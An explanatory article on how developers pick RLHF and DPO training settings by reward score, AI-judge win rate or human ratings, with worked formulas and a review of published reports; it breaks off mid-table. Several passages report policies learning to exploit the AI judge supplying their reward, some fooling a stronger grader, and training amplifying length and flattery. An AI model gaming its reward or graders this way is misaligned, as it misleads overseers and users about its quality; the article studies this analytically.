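# Choosing RLHF training settings by reward-model score and AI-judge win rate

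## Preference fine-tuning, its settings and the scores used to choose them

Preference fine-tuning is a stage in building a language model. Developers train the model on comparisons or scores of responses so that it writes the kind of response people prefer. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with the release of ChatGPT. The result depends on a few settings that developers choose before training, such as the size of each update and how far the model may move from its starting point. Developers cannot work out the right values from theory, so they usually train many versions, score them automatically and keep the highest-scoring one.

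The choice of settings can greatly affect the result of preference fine-tuning. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model with DPO, a common preference fine-tuning method, under a range of settings. The best and worst versions were about 295 points apart on the Elo scale, which is used to rank chess players, giving the best version roughly an 84.5% chance of beating the worst in a single comparison. The gain from the whole training stage was 176 points, and the worst versions finished below the model they had started from. However, an AI model judged the comparisons, and the version it prefers may not be the one that serves people best.

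### From a pretrained model to a tuned one

A pretrained language model continues the text it is given. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example in which Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model named George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and some facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a version of the same model with further training, answered in two sentences and stopped.

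Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) produces most of that difference in format. Developers continue the same next-word training, but on carefully chosen questions with good answers, and the model learns to imitate the answers. They then keep a frozen copy of the resulting model, called the reference model, to measure how far later training moves the model from it.

Imitation teaches a model what to write, but not which of two passable answers is better, so developers also collect preference pairs. A person (or, very often now, another language model) compares two responses to a prompt x and marks the better one. The chosen response is y⁺ and the rejected one is y⁻.

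A reward model turns these pairs into a number. It is usually the SFT model with a small extra layer that outputs a score r(x, y) for any prompt and response. Developers fit it with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for contests between two items, in which the chance that one item wins depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

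A reward difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance of being preferred, and a difference of 2 gives it an 88% chance. For each pair, the training loss is −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), which is small when the reward model scores the chosen response y⁺ well above the rejected response y⁻ and large when it gets the order wrong. Adding 10 to every score would leave the loss unchanged, so a reward of 3.2 is meaningful only relative to other rewards.

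The reinforcement-learning step then trains the language model against this score. The model in training is called the policy, written π, and π₀ is the reference model. The aim is to maximize

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

Here E[ r(x, y) ] is the average reward over prompts x from a training set and responses y that the policy writes. The second term penalizes drift from the reference model π₀. The KL divergence, KL( π ‖ π₀ ), is the average of log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x) over the policy's own responses, where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy assigns to response y after prompt x. It is zero when the two models behave identically. At 5 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), a typical response is about 150 times as likely under the policy as under the reference. The coefficient β sets how much each nat reduces the objective.

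The usual algorithm for this step is proximal policy optimization (PPO). The policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and PPO adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. PPO uses clipping to keep any one batch from changing the policy too much. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) established the overall training sequence. According to Lambert, it used 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for PPO.

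DPO, direct preference optimization, pursues the same objective without a separate reward model and without sampling responses during training. It starts from the exact solution of the objective above, which has a simple form:

π(y|x) is proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

So the ideal policy takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with reward. Solving this for the reward gives r(x, y) = β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss that contains nothing but probabilities the two models can compute:

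DPO loss = −log σ( β · log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − β · log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) )

The first logarithm measures how much more likely the chosen response has become since training began, and the second measures the same for the rejected one. Training widens the gap between them, but it can do this without making the chosen response more likely. Lambert notes that both probabilities often fall, with the rejected one falling further.

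*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced the method, reported results as good as PPO's or better "with virtually no tuning of hyperparameters", the settings developers choose. The claim about tuning has not held up well. According to Lambert, influential DPO models appeared only some months later, once developers had found that the method needed unusually low learning rates. The 295-point spread above also suggests that DPO needs tuning.

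### What each setting does

In the exact solution, **β** controls how strongly reward shifts response probabilities away from the reference model's. If two responses differ in reward by 1, a β of 0.5 multiplies the probability of the better one relative to the other by about 7, and a β of 0.1 multiplies it by about 22,000. Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so a β of 0.1 can hold the trained model close to the reference with one reward model and let it move much further with another whose scores spread more widely. Thinking Machines Lab's *Tutorial 402*, a practitioner's guide to reinforcement-learning settings, calls 0.01 light and 0.05 a good starting point, and warns that 0.1 or more may slow the improvement in reward. The lab's software applies no KL penalty by default.

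For DPO, *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) searched β values of 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3 on one 7-billion-parameter model and 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 on another of similar size. SimPO, a variant of DPO, has an additional setting, for which the same paper listed five values. A full grid with three values of β would therefore have fifteen combinations, even without varying the learning rate.

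By the DPO formula, a larger β should hold the policy closer to the reference, but *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) attributes "overly aggressive updates" to a larger β. The two accounts probably describe different stages of training. At the first step, the policy equals the reference and the gradient of the DPO loss is directly proportional to β, so a larger β gives a larger gradient, although Adam, the usual optimizer, rescales gradients and cancels much of this effect. Later the loss flattens out, and it flattens sooner with a larger β. To reach an implied 90% preference for the chosen response, the gap between the two logarithms in the loss must grow to about 22 nats when β is 0.1, and to about 220 when β is 0.01. A small β therefore allows far more drift, given enough training steps.

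The **learning rate** controls the size of each parameter update. Training becomes unstable if it is too high and makes too little progress if it is too low. Thinking Machines Lab gives a range of 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ for reinforcement learning. In their DPO sweep, Mahadik and colleagues tried 1 × 10⁻⁶, 2 × 10⁻⁶ and 4 × 10⁻⁶ on every model.

The **step count** is the number of updates, each made on one batch of data. More steps move the model further from its starting point and train it on more data. Developers save checkpoints during training, so a single run produces several candidate models, and choosing when to stop means choosing among them.

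A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the **sampling temperature** controls how the system draws from those probabilities. At 1, the system uses the probabilities unchanged. Lower values favor more likely tokens, and at 0 the system always picks the most likely one.

During reinforcement learning, the sampling temperature determines which responses the reward model scores. The algorithm can only reinforce responses that the policy generates, so a low temperature limits the range it can learn from, while a high one adds variety but also produces more poor responses. Thinking Machines Lab gives 0.7 to 1.0 as the usual range. Standard DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, so temperature matters only when those pairs are generated.

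The sampling temperature used in evaluation changes the text that a judge or reward model scores, but not the model's parameters. The same checkpoint can therefore score differently at 0.3 and at 1.0. A developer who tries several evaluation temperatures and reports the best result has selected a setting, as they would by trying several values of β. That result applies to what users see only if the released product runs at the same temperature.

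β, learning rate and step count partly stand in for one another, because all three govern how far the policy drifts. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, tracked KL divergence through PPO runs and found that without a penalty it rose roughly as the square of the number of steps. A crude picture explains why. If every update moves the parameters about the same distance in about the same direction, total movement is learning rate times steps, and near the starting point KL grows as the square of the movement. Halving the learning rate and doubling the steps should then end in about the same place. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) contains such a pair in its sweep: a learning rate of one millionth for 104 updates, and two millionths for 52.

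A KL penalty affects the same trade-off by keeping the policy closer to its starting point. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human raters and compared runs with different penalties. At any given distance from the starting policy, the large model's score was the same regardless of the penalty. They likened the penalty's effect on this score to stopping training early, but cautioned that the result might be sensitive to their other settings.

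The substitution has limits, because taking fewer steps cannot fix a learning rate high enough to destabilize training, and a run with twice the steps has learned from twice the data. Policies that have drifted equally far can also behave differently. As Gao and colleagues point out, a policy can move a long way in directions unrelated to reward, and a small, targeted change can alter its behavior a great deal.

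The small-model study of SFT and DPO varied the learning rate first, with β held at 0.2, and then varied β at the best learning rate. This procedure tests only combinations that have β at 0.2 or the learning rate at that best value, so it can miss a better one, such as a smaller β with a lower learning rate. The differences in that study were modest, so it may have lost little. The risk is larger with a spread like the one Mahadik and colleagues found, and they recommend searching β and learning rate together.

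### The scores available for choosing

Validation loss takes the least compute of the scores. Developers hold back some preference pairs from training and compute the DPO loss on them, which requires no new text from the model. But β is part of the loss formula, so the same policy gets different losses at different values of β, and differences across a sweep partly reflect β itself. The pairs also consist of existing text, often from other models, so the loss is a poor measure of what the policy itself writes. In practice, validation loss is a poor way to choose settings. Mahadik and colleagues rated each choice from 0 (the best configuration available) to 1 (the worst), and picking the lowest validation loss scored between 0.50 and 0.62 on average, depending on the benchmarks they used to define "best".

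Mean reward on held-out prompts comes next in compute required. The policy writes responses to prompts it has not trained on, and a reward model scores each one in a single pass. This measures the policy's own writing, but the reward model is often the same one used in training. If training has taught the policy that, for instance, confident phrasing earns reward whether or not the content is right, that reward model will also give high scores to confident phrasing on the new prompts. DPO doesn't use a separate reward model, so its users must get one from elsewhere to compute this score, and the score will reflect any faults that model has.

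An AI judge is a language model that reads a prompt and a response and grades the response, or reads two responses and picks the better one. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers the new model's response to a baseline's. Three public benchmarks made the use of AI judges routine. MT-Bench uses two-turn conversations, AlpacaEval compares single answers on about 800 instructions, and Arena-Hard takes difficult prompts from a website where people compare chatbots. They replaced human evaluators with models such as GPT-4 to save money.

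The judge can be a different model from the one that supplied the training signal, which is an advantage over mean reward. But earlier research cited by Mahadik and colleagues found that judges favor responses for their position in the prompt, their length, and their resemblance to the judge's own writing. A length-controlled win rate adjusts statistically for length. Win rate also doesn't measure whether a user would have followed the advice or been glad of it afterward. Scores also vary when the same model is tested repeatedly. Lambert reports a standard deviation of 1.24 points on a version of AlpacaEval in the Olmo 3 project, an open language-model effort.

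In the study by Mahadik and colleagues, DPO training took 8,454 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. Evaluation took another 3,395 hours, more than a quarter of the total. It covered eleven benchmarks and intermediate checkpoints, and used two judges.

Human ratings cost by far the most. It takes about 2,500 comparisons to distinguish a true 52% preference rate from 50% by two standard errors, so testing twelve configurations this way takes about 30,000. Gao and colleagues used a simulated human in their experiments because real labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed. Developers therefore tend to collect human ratings only for the last few candidates, if at all.

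Human ratings also have gaps. The raters are often paid contractors rather than the eventual users, and they usually see one exchange and judge it quickly. Lambert observes that longer answers can seem more thorough or trustworthy to someone reading in a hurry. Raters who don't check a claim also can't mark it down for being false. Human preference is still the closest of these measures to what developers want, but it measures only how a response strikes someone at the time.

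### Training and selection

*Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) introduces two variants of DPO that also use numerical ratings of responses. For one variant, the experimenters used AI-judge win rates to choose a setting that governs how far to trust the ratings. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with five values of the setting, and its win rates on AlpacaEval ranged from 11.68% to 23.38%, with standard errors of about 1.1 to 1.5 points. The model scored 15.11% before preference training. They used the value with the highest win rate in their other experiments. On a different family of models, another value was best.

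Training adjusted billions of parameters within each run to lower a loss, and selection then compared the five finished runs and kept one. Both steps are optimization, but selection is much cruder because it has only five candidates and no gradient to follow. Selection also introduced the AlpacaEval judge's scores, which training never used, so the judge's preferences, including any preference for longer responses, helped determine which model was kept.

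Developers commonly try many settings and keep the best. For a new base model, Lambert recommends trying ten learning rates across a wide range, then a narrower set around the best one, and then repeating the best few with different random seeds (the numbers that determine a run's random choices). He says the goal is to sample many points to get the strongest model possible, and adds that developers must distinguish a model that is really better from one that got a lucky evaluation result. A run that scored well partly by luck will tend to do worse when retested.

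A score can mislead by chance, but it can also consistently favor the wrong thing. The table below shows invented figures for a sweep of four PPO runs. Both percentages are shares of comparisons won against the reference model, whose answers average 180 words.

| Run (invented) | β | Learning rate | Mean reward | AI-judge win rate | Mean length in words | Human preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
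| A | 0.10 | 0.5 millionths | 0.4 | 54% | 185 | 55% |
| B | 0.10 | 1 millionth | 0.9 | 61% | 210 | **62%** |
| C | 0.03 | 1 millionth | 1.3 | 66% | 265 | 60% |
| D | 0.01 | 2 millionths | **1.9** | **71%** | 390 | 53% |

A developer who chooses by mean reward or by the AI judge releases run D. One who wants to keep answers as close as possible to their old length releases A, and one who can afford human raters releases B. Suppose people prefer somewhat fuller answers only up to a point, while the reward model and the judge have both learned to favor longer answers without limit. Training would then lengthen answers in every run, most of all where β is small and the learning rate is high. Either automatic score would select the run whose answers had lengthened most. The agreement between the two scores would look like confirmation, but it would come from their shared bias toward length.

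Choosing β by reward has a further problem, which does not depend on any bias toward length. Take two values, β₁ smaller than β₂, and suppose training solves the objective exactly for each. Call the resulting average rewards R₁ and R₂ and the drifts K₁ and K₂. Each policy is the best one for its own β, so

R₁ − β₁K₁ ≥ R₂ − β₁K₂ and R₂ − β₂K₂ ≥ R₁ − β₂K₁

Adding these gives (β₂ − β₁)(K₁ − K₂) ≥ 0, so K₁ is at least as large as K₂. The first inequality then makes R₁ at least as large as R₂, so a smaller β never yields a lower reward. A sweep that ranks values of β by mean reward, using the reward model from training, will therefore tend to pick the smallest value in the grid, which weakens the KL penalty. The smallest value will not win every time, because real runs stop short of the exact solution and a very small β can make a run fail. But for a developer who uses β to limit drift, the reward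 score is not a reliable guide to how much drift is too much.

Reward and win rate can also rank variants differently in published results. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* compared the win rate, reward and answer length of several DPO variants on a 1-billion-parameter model, using 224 prompts. The variant with the largest gain in reward, β-DPO, won 57.59% of its comparisons against ordinary DPO. One of the paper's own variants won 60.27%, with a smaller gain in reward and slightly shorter answers. The difference in win rate is about six prompts, too few to settle which variant is better, and the paper states that its confidence intervals do not adjust for selection among configurations.

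## What published training reports say about how settings were chosen

Reward, AI-judge win rate and human preference can each rank a different run highest, so it matters which of them developers have used to choose settings. Training reports usually list the final settings, but they are less consistent about listing the values developers tried, and some omit the score used to choose among them.

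### Wide searches for the cheaper stages

In 2020, OpenAI used RLHF to train language models to summarize Reddit posts. The developers searched for settings much more thoroughly in supervised fine-tuning and reward-model training than in PPO. They tried at least seven learning rates for supervised fine-tuning and at least seven for the reward model. They also trained between three and ten copies of the reward model with different random seeds and kept the one that did best on held-out human comparisons. For PPO, they set the learning rate after a little experimentation and a rough extrapolation across model sizes. Both main runs used a β of 0.05, and the developers did not explain how they chose it.

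The compute required probably explains the difference. Reinforcement learning on the 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 320 GPU-days, so trying seven learning rates would have taken more than six years of GPU time. The developers did train policies with different β values and have people compare the summaries, but they did so with an earlier reward model, to see how far they could optimize against it before quality fell.

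They also reserved 1,913 posts for choosing between models and left those posts out of the final evaluations. Any luck that helped a model win on the reserved posts therefore did not inflate its published results.

Two years later, OpenAI searched PPO's settings more widely for InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports trying learning rates from 2.55 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.55 × 10⁻⁵ on models with 1.3 and 6 billion parameters. Every run with a rate above 8.05 × 10⁻⁶ diverged unless its updates also included pretraining text. For the 175-billion-parameter model, OpenAI had enough compute to try only two rates, 2.55 × 10⁻⁶ and 3.74 × 10⁻⁶.

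### Human ratings and reward scores in InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues chose the final InstructGPT models by keeping the PPO checkpoints whose responses contractors rated highest on a scale from 1 to 7. They also used human ratings to compare values of β, the coefficient of the KL penalty. Ratings were poor at 0 and 2, and best at around 0.01 to 0.02. They trained the models with 0.02. Ranking by reward would have tended to favor lower values.

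For supervised fine-tuning, the developers chose settings by reward-model score. They tried seven learning rates on the smaller models and five on the largest, varied the number of passes over the data, and kept the models that scored highest on held-out prompts. If they had gone by validation loss, they would have stopped training after one pass. They trained for sixteen because both reward scores and human ratings kept improving, and they found that reward predicted human preference better than validation loss did.

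This is evidence for choosing by reward, but it comes from supervised fine-tuning, which doesn't train the model to raise that reward. PPO does, so the reward score may work less well for choosing PPO runs than for choosing supervised models.

InstructGPT's developers also used reward-model scores to set up some of the models they compared it with. They trained versions of GPT-3 on two public collections of tasks, FLAN and T0, and picked the checkpoints with the highest reward. They also compared InstructGPT with the original GPT-3, with a set of examples placed before each prompt. Two of the researchers spent an hour each looking for good examples, and the developers used the set that earned the higher reward.

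OpenAI chose its InstructGPT PPO models by human ratings and the competing models by reward-model score, then compared them using human ratings. Selecting InstructGPT on the same kind of score used in the comparison gave it some advantage. That advantage was probably small compared with InstructGPT's lead, since raters preferred its largest model to GPT-3 with examples in the prompt 71% of the time.

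Ouyang and colleagues added pretraining text to PPO training because PPO had made their models worse on several public benchmarks, including tests of reading comprehension. They varied the weight given to this text on the 1.3-billion-parameter model. At weights of 20 or more, the model recovered its losses on two reading benchmarks, but its reward fell as the weight rose. Human ratings barely changed. They used a weight of 27.8. Choosing by reward alone would have favored a weight of zero, which would have left the benchmark losses in place.

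Raising the KL penalty coefficient β to 2.0, a hundred times the usual value, still did not repair the benchmark losses, and it sharply reduced reward.

### Searching with simulated raters

Using human ratings to choose every setting is expensive. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois and colleagues (2023) paid crowdworkers $242 to evaluate one model on 805 instructions. They also prompted language models to imitate human raters. The same evaluation cost about $10 with these simulated raters, or about $12 per thousand comparisons.

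AlpacaFarm tuned six training methods using AI raters in place of people, measuring each model's win rate against an older OpenAI model. It then trained some of the methods on real human preferences, trying only settings within the ranges found with the AI raters, and had people judge the results. The two procedures ranked the methods in nearly the same order.

Simulated and human preferences agreed about methods but led to different settings. The best β for PPO was 0.002 with simulated preferences and 0.02 with human ones. Dubois and colleagues note that a suitable value depends on the scale of the reward scores and on when training stops. A simulated search can narrow the range, but a developer who copied its β into the human version would have set the penalty to a tenth of its best value.

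The choice of simulated rater also affected when to stop training. PPO's win rate usually peaked early, both with human raters and with a varied pool of simulated raters whose answers included deliberate noise. A single GPT-4 prompt agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another, but the win rate showed no such peak when that prompt was the rater, so a developer relying on it would have trained for too long.

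The researchers left two of the six methods, Quark and binary reward conditioning, out of the human evaluation because they did poorly during development. This saved money, but people then checked only methods that had already done well in simulation, so the evaluation would not have shown whether the simulated raters had undervalued a method that people liked.

Dubois and colleagues adjusted PPO to keep training stable and finish within a tight compute budget, as well as to improve response quality. They started the value model, a second network that PPO uses to predict reward, from the reward model because early trials reached much higher reward that way.

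### Tuning competing methods separately

Research papers often compare a new training method with older ones, and a poorly tuned older method makes the new one look better. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) warned that earlier research may have underestimated this problem. They compared SimPO, their variant of DPO, with DPO and seven other methods on four starting models. The best learning rate differed between methods, so they tuned it separately for each, trying 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 1 millionth. *AlpacaFarm* had run DPO at 10 millionths, ten times the highest of these rates.

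Meng and colleagues ran separate searches for DPO and SimPO, and the SimPO search was larger. For DPO, they listed three values of β. For SimPO, they listed two values of β and six of a second setting, the margin by which the chosen response must outscore the rejected one. With four learning rates, a full grid would contain 12 combinations for DPO and 48 for SimPO.

A method tried with more combinations of settings has more chances of a lucky score. If all the combinations were equally good and each score had independent random error of about 1.4 points, the best of 48 would beat the best of 12 by a little under a point on average. SimPO's largest lead over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 was 6.4 points, so such luck explains little of it. The larger grid could also have helped SimPO by including settings that suited it better.

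The grid may also have been too narrow. For three of the four starting models, the chosen SimPO learning rate or margin was at the edge of the range searched, so values further out might have done better. Meng and colleagues recommend margins between 0.5 and 1.5, but two of the four they chose, 0.3 and 1.6, fall outside that range.

The paper's appendix gives the search ranges but not the score used to choose the final settings. According to the appendix, the learning rate greatly affected benchmark performance, so the settings were probably chosen by one or more of the chat benchmarks the paper reports: AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. If so, the published scores are somewhat inflated, because each configuration was chosen partly for lucky results on the same benchmarks.

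Choosing training settings by chat benchmark scores can also miss declines in other abilities. Most of the methods, including SimPO, lowered scores on a test of school mathematics in at least one setup. Meng and colleagues list the choice of training settings as one possible cause.

They also chose an evaluation temperature by testing five values from 0.1 to 0.9 with DPO on one Llama 3 model. They then used 0.9 for every method on both Llama 3 models. If this favored any method, it was probably DPO.

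### Two choices by automatic score in 2026

*Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* also used AlpacaEval to tune its other new method, which has a setting for how noisy the ratings are. The experimenters tried five values of this setting on the same 7-billion-parameter model. Win rates ranged from 2.43% to 23.45%, and the worst was far below the model's score before preference training. The experimenters again kept the best value, and reused the best values for both methods on two other models of similar size.

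They fixed β at 0.1 and the learning rate at one millionth, which they describe as standard choices, and did not search the settings that the new methods share with DPO. Mahadik and colleagues found large differences between combinations of β and learning rate, so the best value of a new setting might depend on them.

The paper's main comparison also uses AlpacaEval, averaging its win rates with those from Arena-Hard over three models. The experimenters had tuned their methods on one of these models, so for that model AlpacaEval helped both to choose the settings and to measure the result. The other two models give a fairer test because the settings were not tuned on them.

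The paper labels these figures as win rates against the starting model, but it lists the starting model at 15.11%, and a model compared with itself should win about half the time. The opponent was probably GPT-4, which the paper names as the opponent in other tests.

The chosen values did not carry over to much smaller models. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the best value of the first method's setting was 0.005 instead of 0.1, which gives the ratings twenty times as much weight. The experimenters also retuned the competing methods at this scale. They then picked each method's best pass through the training data to represent it, which added another round of selection by win rate.

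The second choice was whether to use a KL penalty at all. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained policies on scores from AI judges. They used GRPO, a relative of PPO that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. They left out the KL penalty because they had not seen it improve performance.

The published sweep compared penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 with no penalty. A stronger model that did not supply the training reward graded the results, which was a better test than ranking them by training reward. At every weight, the policies learned to exploit the judge that supplied their training reward.

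But the sweep used only one judge, which gave scores without reasoning first. Liu and colleagues also omitted the KL penalty when training with judges that did reason, and some of those policies learned to fool the stronger model as well. The penalty is partly a precaution against faults that don't show up in the available scores, so finding that it doesn't raise a score is weak evidence that a developer can safely remove it. InstructGPT's human raters gave poor ratings to a model trained without the penalty, though the models and training methods were too different for a direct comparison.

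Compute again limited how much the researchers could try. A full policy run with a reasoning judge took about 120 hours on 64 GPUs, half of which ran the judge. That is about 320 GPU-days, the same as for OpenAI's summarization model in 2020, though on newer chips.

### One learning rate and no sweep

RLHF can work without a search over learning rates. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt OpenAI's summarization project with open models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They used a learning rate of 3e-6 for supervised fine-tuning, reward modeling and PPO at every model size, whereas OpenAI had used 1.5e-5 and 7e-6 for PPO on its two models. They didn't try other rates, but they trained with four random seeds and included the failed runs in their analysis.

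Larger models wrote better summaries, as in the original project, and the two larger ones outperformed OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter model. Beating a smaller model is not a demanding test, and a sweep might have produced better summaries. GPT-3.5 judged the summaries, so its biases could affect the results, but the researchers did not use its scores to choose settings from a sweep. The single learning rate may have come from informal trials, as most default values do.

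Huang and colleagues, who rebuilt OpenAI's project in detail, write that OpenAI ran separate sweeps for all three stages, including PPO. OpenAI's account describes sweeps for the first two stages but only limited experimentation for PPO.

They also document more than twenty implementation details that a table of learning rates and β values would leave out. One is turning off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. PPO compares a response's probabilities before and after an update, and dropout changes those probabilities at random. Two teams can report the same settings and still train differently because of such details.

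### The recipes compared

The table lists learning rates in millionths.

| Project and stage | What the developers tried | Score that decided |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summarization (2020), supervised | At least 7 learning rates | Not stated |
| OpenAI summarization (2020), reward model | At least 7 learning rates, 3 to 10 seeds | Held-out human comparisons |
| OpenAI summarization (2020), PPO | A few trials, range not given | Not stated |
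| Ouyang and colleagues, supervised | 5 or 7 learning rates, number of passes | Reward-model score |
| Ouyang and colleagues, PPO | Learning rates 2.55 to 25.5 (two values on the largest model); β from 0 to 2 | Human ratings |
| Dubois and colleagues, simulated PPO | β and other settings, ranges not given | Simulated win rate |
| Dubois and colleagues, human-feedback PPO | Ranges taken from simulation | Apparently human win rate |
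| Meng and colleagues, DPO | Learning rates 0.3 to 1; β from 0.01 to 0.1 | Not stated, probably chat benchmarks |
| Meng and colleagues, SimPO | Learning rates 0.3 to 1; β of 2.0 and 2.5; margin 0.3 to 1.6 | Not stated, probably chat benchmarks |
| *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* | 5 values for each of two new settings; β and learning rate fixed | AlpacaEval win rate |
| Liu and colleagues, policy training | KL penalty weight from 0 to 0.1 | Score from a stronger AI judge |
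| Huang and colleagues, all stages | One learning rate, 3; four seeds | No selection among rates |

Only the InstructGPT project clearly used human ratings to choose the settings of its final reinforcement-learning runs. Later projects relied mostly on automatic scores. This may be partly because OpenAI was building a model for its customers, while most of the later researchers were comparing methods.

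Published accounts also omit many failed runs. Ouyang and colleagues reported the learning rates at which training broke down, and Huang and colleagues kept their failed seeds, but developers can publish a winning configuration without reporting how many others they tried.

Reports may also omit private checks by people. Developers may read samples from the leading candidates, or ask colleagues to try them, and reject one that scores well but writes badly. If a report doesn't mention such checks, that doesn't show that the developers chose by automatic score alone.

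Companies that keep their training methods secret are even harder to assess. They have more money for human ratings than most university groups, and they can test candidate models on their own users. They may therefore depend less on public benchmarks than published papers suggest, or they may use private automatic scores with faults that outsiders cannot examine. InstructGPT is an unusually detailed account from such a company, but it describes how OpenAI worked in 2022.

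## Theory: why the top-scoring run is worse than its score

The highest-scoring run in a sweep is usually worse than its score suggests, partly because of luck and partly because of consistent faults in the score. On average, choosing by a score with ordinary random error still beats choosing at random, but consistent faults can lead a developer to choose a model worse than the one training started from.

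### Luck

Suppose that each run's score is its true quality plus an independent random error, and that both follow normal distributions across runs. Gao and colleagues give a formula for the true quality to expect from a run with a given score:

expected quality = average quality + (score − average score) × Var(quality) / ( Var(quality) + Var(error) )

Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. The fraction at the end is the share of a run's lead that is real.

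If a sweep has 20 configurations whose true quality has a standard deviation of 1 point, and the evaluation's error has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, then true quality accounts for 1 / (1 + 2.25), or 31%, of the variance in scores. The scores have a standard deviation of 1.8 points, and the highest of 20 normal draws is typically 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 3.4 points above average. Its true quality is only about 1.0 point above average, or 31% of that lead. The run with the highest true quality is typically 1.9 points above average, but the developer will often pick a different one.

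With 100 configurations, the winner would score 4.5 points above average but actually be 1.4 points better than average. The larger sweep finds a better run, but the score overstates its quality by 3.1 points instead of 2.3. Halving the error to 0.75 points helps more than adding configurations. With 20 configurations, the winner would then score 2.3 points above average and actually be 1.5 points better. If all the error came from the choice of prompts, halving it would take four times as many prompts.

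In this formula, expected quality always rises with the score. Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall while the score kept rising, so they concluded that their simulations contained some other kind of error.

The formula can be hard to apply to a real sweep. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* reports AlpacaEval win rates of 2.43%, 17.68%, 19.07%, 23.45% and 19.59% for five values of its rating-noise setting, in order of increasing trust in the ratings. The last four have standard errors of about 1.4 to 1.5 points. The best value leads the runner-up by 3.9 points, which would be just under two standard errors of the difference (2.0 points each) if the errors were independent.

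But every run answered the same prompts. A prompt that all the models handle badly lowers every score without changing the differences between them, so the lead has a smaller standard error than it would if the runs' errors were independent. If the two runs' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the lead would be about 1.4 points, and the lead would be 2.7 standard errors. Picking the best of several runs also exaggerates its lead, but not by much here. Among four equally good runs with independent errors of this size, the best would beat the second-best by about 1 point on average. The chosen value was probably better than its neighbors, though perhaps by less than 3.9 points.

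How far the winner's expected win rate falls below its score depends on whether the failed run, at 2.43%, is included. Without it, the scores have a variance of 6.1, of which random error accounts for about 2.0. Under the formula, 67% of the winner's lead over the average is then real, and its expected win rate is near 22.3%. Including the failed run raises the variance to 66 and the real share of the lead to 97%. The lower estimate is more sensible because the failed run reveals little about how the four good values compare, although a variance based on four numbers is very rough. Sweeps often contain a few disastrous runs, which violate the formula's assumption that quality is normally distributed.

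The paper's standard errors also account only for the choice of prompts. They leave out random variation between training runs, which a developer can measure only by repeating the run with other random seeds.

### What a smaller β does to reward and to everything else

Unlike random error, a consistent fault in the reward also affects training. The exact solution of the training objective multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β), where r is the reward. Write λ for 1/β, so that λ rises as the KL penalty weakens. For a given prompt, the policy's average value of any trait t is

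E[t] = Σ π₀(y) t(y) e^(λr(y)) / Σ π₀(y) e^(λr(y))

where both sums run over all possible responses y. Differentiating with respect to λ brings down a factor of r in both sums, and the quotient rule gives

dE[t]/dλ = E[t·r] − E[t]·E[r] = Cov(t, r)

The covariance Cov(t, r) is positive when, among the responses the policy currently gives to that prompt, those with more of the trait tend to get higher reward. Averaging over prompts gives the rate for the whole model.

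If the trait is the reward itself, the covariance becomes Var(r), which is never negative. This agrees with the earlier result that, at the exact optimum, ranking by training reward favors the smallest β. The variance also gives the rate at which the reward rises. The reward stops rising only when all the responses the policy still gives to a prompt earn the same reward.

The same rule applies to traits that nobody chose to reward. Responses become longer if longer ones get higher rewards on average, and more flattering if flattering ones do. True quality rises only while it has a positive covariance with the reward, and that covariance changes as the policy changes.

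Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived the total change from the reference model, which in the notation used here is

E_π[t] − E_π₀[t] = Cov_π₀( t, e^(r/β) ) / E_π₀[ e^(r/β) ]

When β is large, e^(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, so the change is roughly Cov(t, r)/β. Flattery then rises if flattering responses have a higher average reward than the others. As β shrinks, the exponential puts more weight on the highest rewards. A few flattering responses with very high rewards can then make flattery rise, even if flattering responses get lower rewards on average.

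### An example with three responses

Suppose a model has three possible responses to a prompt. The first is accurate, the second unhelpful, and the third flattering and wrong. The reference model gives them with probabilities 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01. The reward model scores them 1, 0 and 2, but their true qualities are 1, 0 and −1. The table shows the exact optimum for several values of β.

| β | KL divergence in nats | Share of flattering responses | Average reward | Average true quality |
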